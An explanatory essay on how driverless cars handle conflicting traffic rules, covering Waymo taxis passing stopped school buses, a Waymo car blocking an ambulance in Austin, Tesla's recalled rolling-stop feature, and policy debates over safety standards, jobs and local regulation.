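Crash statistics can miss a serious failure. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In September 2025 Waymo's taxis began driving on after stopping for school buses, while the signals were still active. The Austin school district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November. In one, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

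The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses, and this rule sometimes took precedence over the one protecting children getting off a school bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

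Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for school buses. In December the company's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault, so the kind of comparison in its crash data would not have revealed it.

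Correcting the order of priorities didn't end the violations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car may have had the right rule but broke it because a person gave it the wrong information. Germany's remote supervisors could make the same mistake.

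Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the taxi did. Software that learned norms from what drivers do would have wrongly learned on that street that passing the bus was acceptable.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's software fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both claims can be true, since most of the later incidents may have happened last winter. Tickets alone were apparently a weak incentive. The Austin school district had issued 25 by March, and Waymo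 paid each one on time, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Blocking an ambulance

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo taxi on its way to a passenger stopped across a street in Austin, in front of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. It blocked the way for about a minute. No remote employee resolved the problem, and a police officer got in and drove the car away, as Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reported. By then, the city had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo's cars since July 2024.

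The same rule about getting out of the way had caused the errors at the school buses. Giving it more priority makes a car less likely to hold up an ambulance but more likely to pass a school bus, so adjusting the priority can't fix both problems. The car has to work out what each vehicle needs it to do, in places where police may be directing traffic the wrong way down a street.

California's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and they let local officials send an electronic order that keeps driverless cars out of an emergency area. The order seems more useful, because it works before a car gets in the way. The state's penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes would not have applied in the Austin case.

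### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's rolling stops were deliberate, unlike what the cars did in the school-bus and ambulance cases, which nobody wanted. From October 2020, Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Many human drivers do the same with less care. The software did it only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

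NHTSA objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and switched the feature off with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

Musk's argument is stronger than it looks, because a stop sign is meant to make drivers check for others, and a car with cameras on every side can check while moving. But a full stop also gives the car more time to detect a pedestrian its cameras have missed, and it shows people on foot, who can't know what the software has detected, that the car is giving way. If a stop sign is pointless at some junctions, a city can replace it with a yield sign, a change that would apply to every driver and that residents could oppose.

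The recall established that the law should take priority over custom when the two differ, at least at stop signs, but it did not permanently end the behaviour. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles, partly because the software might enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely.

### Should the cars be there at all?

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that delay also leads to injuries, although nobody can identify the people who would have been spared. If Waymo's results hold, its taxis have about 310 fewer injury crashes than ordinary drivers over every 100 million miles, including 20 fewer serious ones. Driverless cars may also give independence to people who can't drive because of age, disability or a lost licence.

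How many injuries driverless cars prevent depends on which trips they replace. A driverless taxi ride that replaces a drive home from the pub probably prevents more harm than the average ride. One that replaces a bus journey puts another car on the road, and buses are already very safe.

In Britain, much of the 2026 debate has been about how well the cars must drive before they are allowed on the roads. Some respondents to the government's call for evidence thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low for machines that never get tired, and feared it would reduce public support. Research by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase support. Companies answered that nobody has defined a higher standard or knows how to measure it. The government sided with the companies, mainly because it expects a stricter test to delay the safety benefits.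 That argument is sound if the cars meet the lower standard, but the evidence that they can comes from American streets, and Britain had no large-scale deployment to test it on.

Safety standards don't cover jobs. The British government has predicted that the driverless-car industry could create 38,000 jobs and add £42 billion to the economy by 2035. But more than 300,000 people in England hold licences to drive taxis or private-hire cars, and few of them are likely to get the new jobs. Everyone benefits from safer streets, but the losses fall on these drivers, who often borrowed money to buy their vehicles. That is a reason to help them through the change, but a much weaker reason to keep a more dangerous way of driving in order to employ them.

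The effect on street space is harder to settle, because robotaxis also drive without passengers. If a taxi drives 4 miles empty for every 6 with a passenger, a 6-mile trip puts 10 miles of traffic on the road instead of 6. Shared rides could reverse this, and fewer private cars would free parking space, but removing the driver guarantees neither. A city can charge for empty miles if it has the authority.

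Many cities have no power to regulate driverless cars. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so Austin could collect complaints but could not set conditions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to attend the city's public meeting about the ambulance and said it had already answered officials' questions in private briefings. Such briefings exclude the residents who share the street with the cars and who, unlike passengers, never agreed to do so, though they may well be a quicker way to fix a routing problem.

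British law gives local government more say. A company that wants to run a driverless service resembling a taxi needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority. The authority might withhold consent to protect existing drivers, and a refusal could delay a service that would prevent injuries. But the requirement lets a council ask, before the service starts, where empty taxis will wait and how an ambulance crew can move one.
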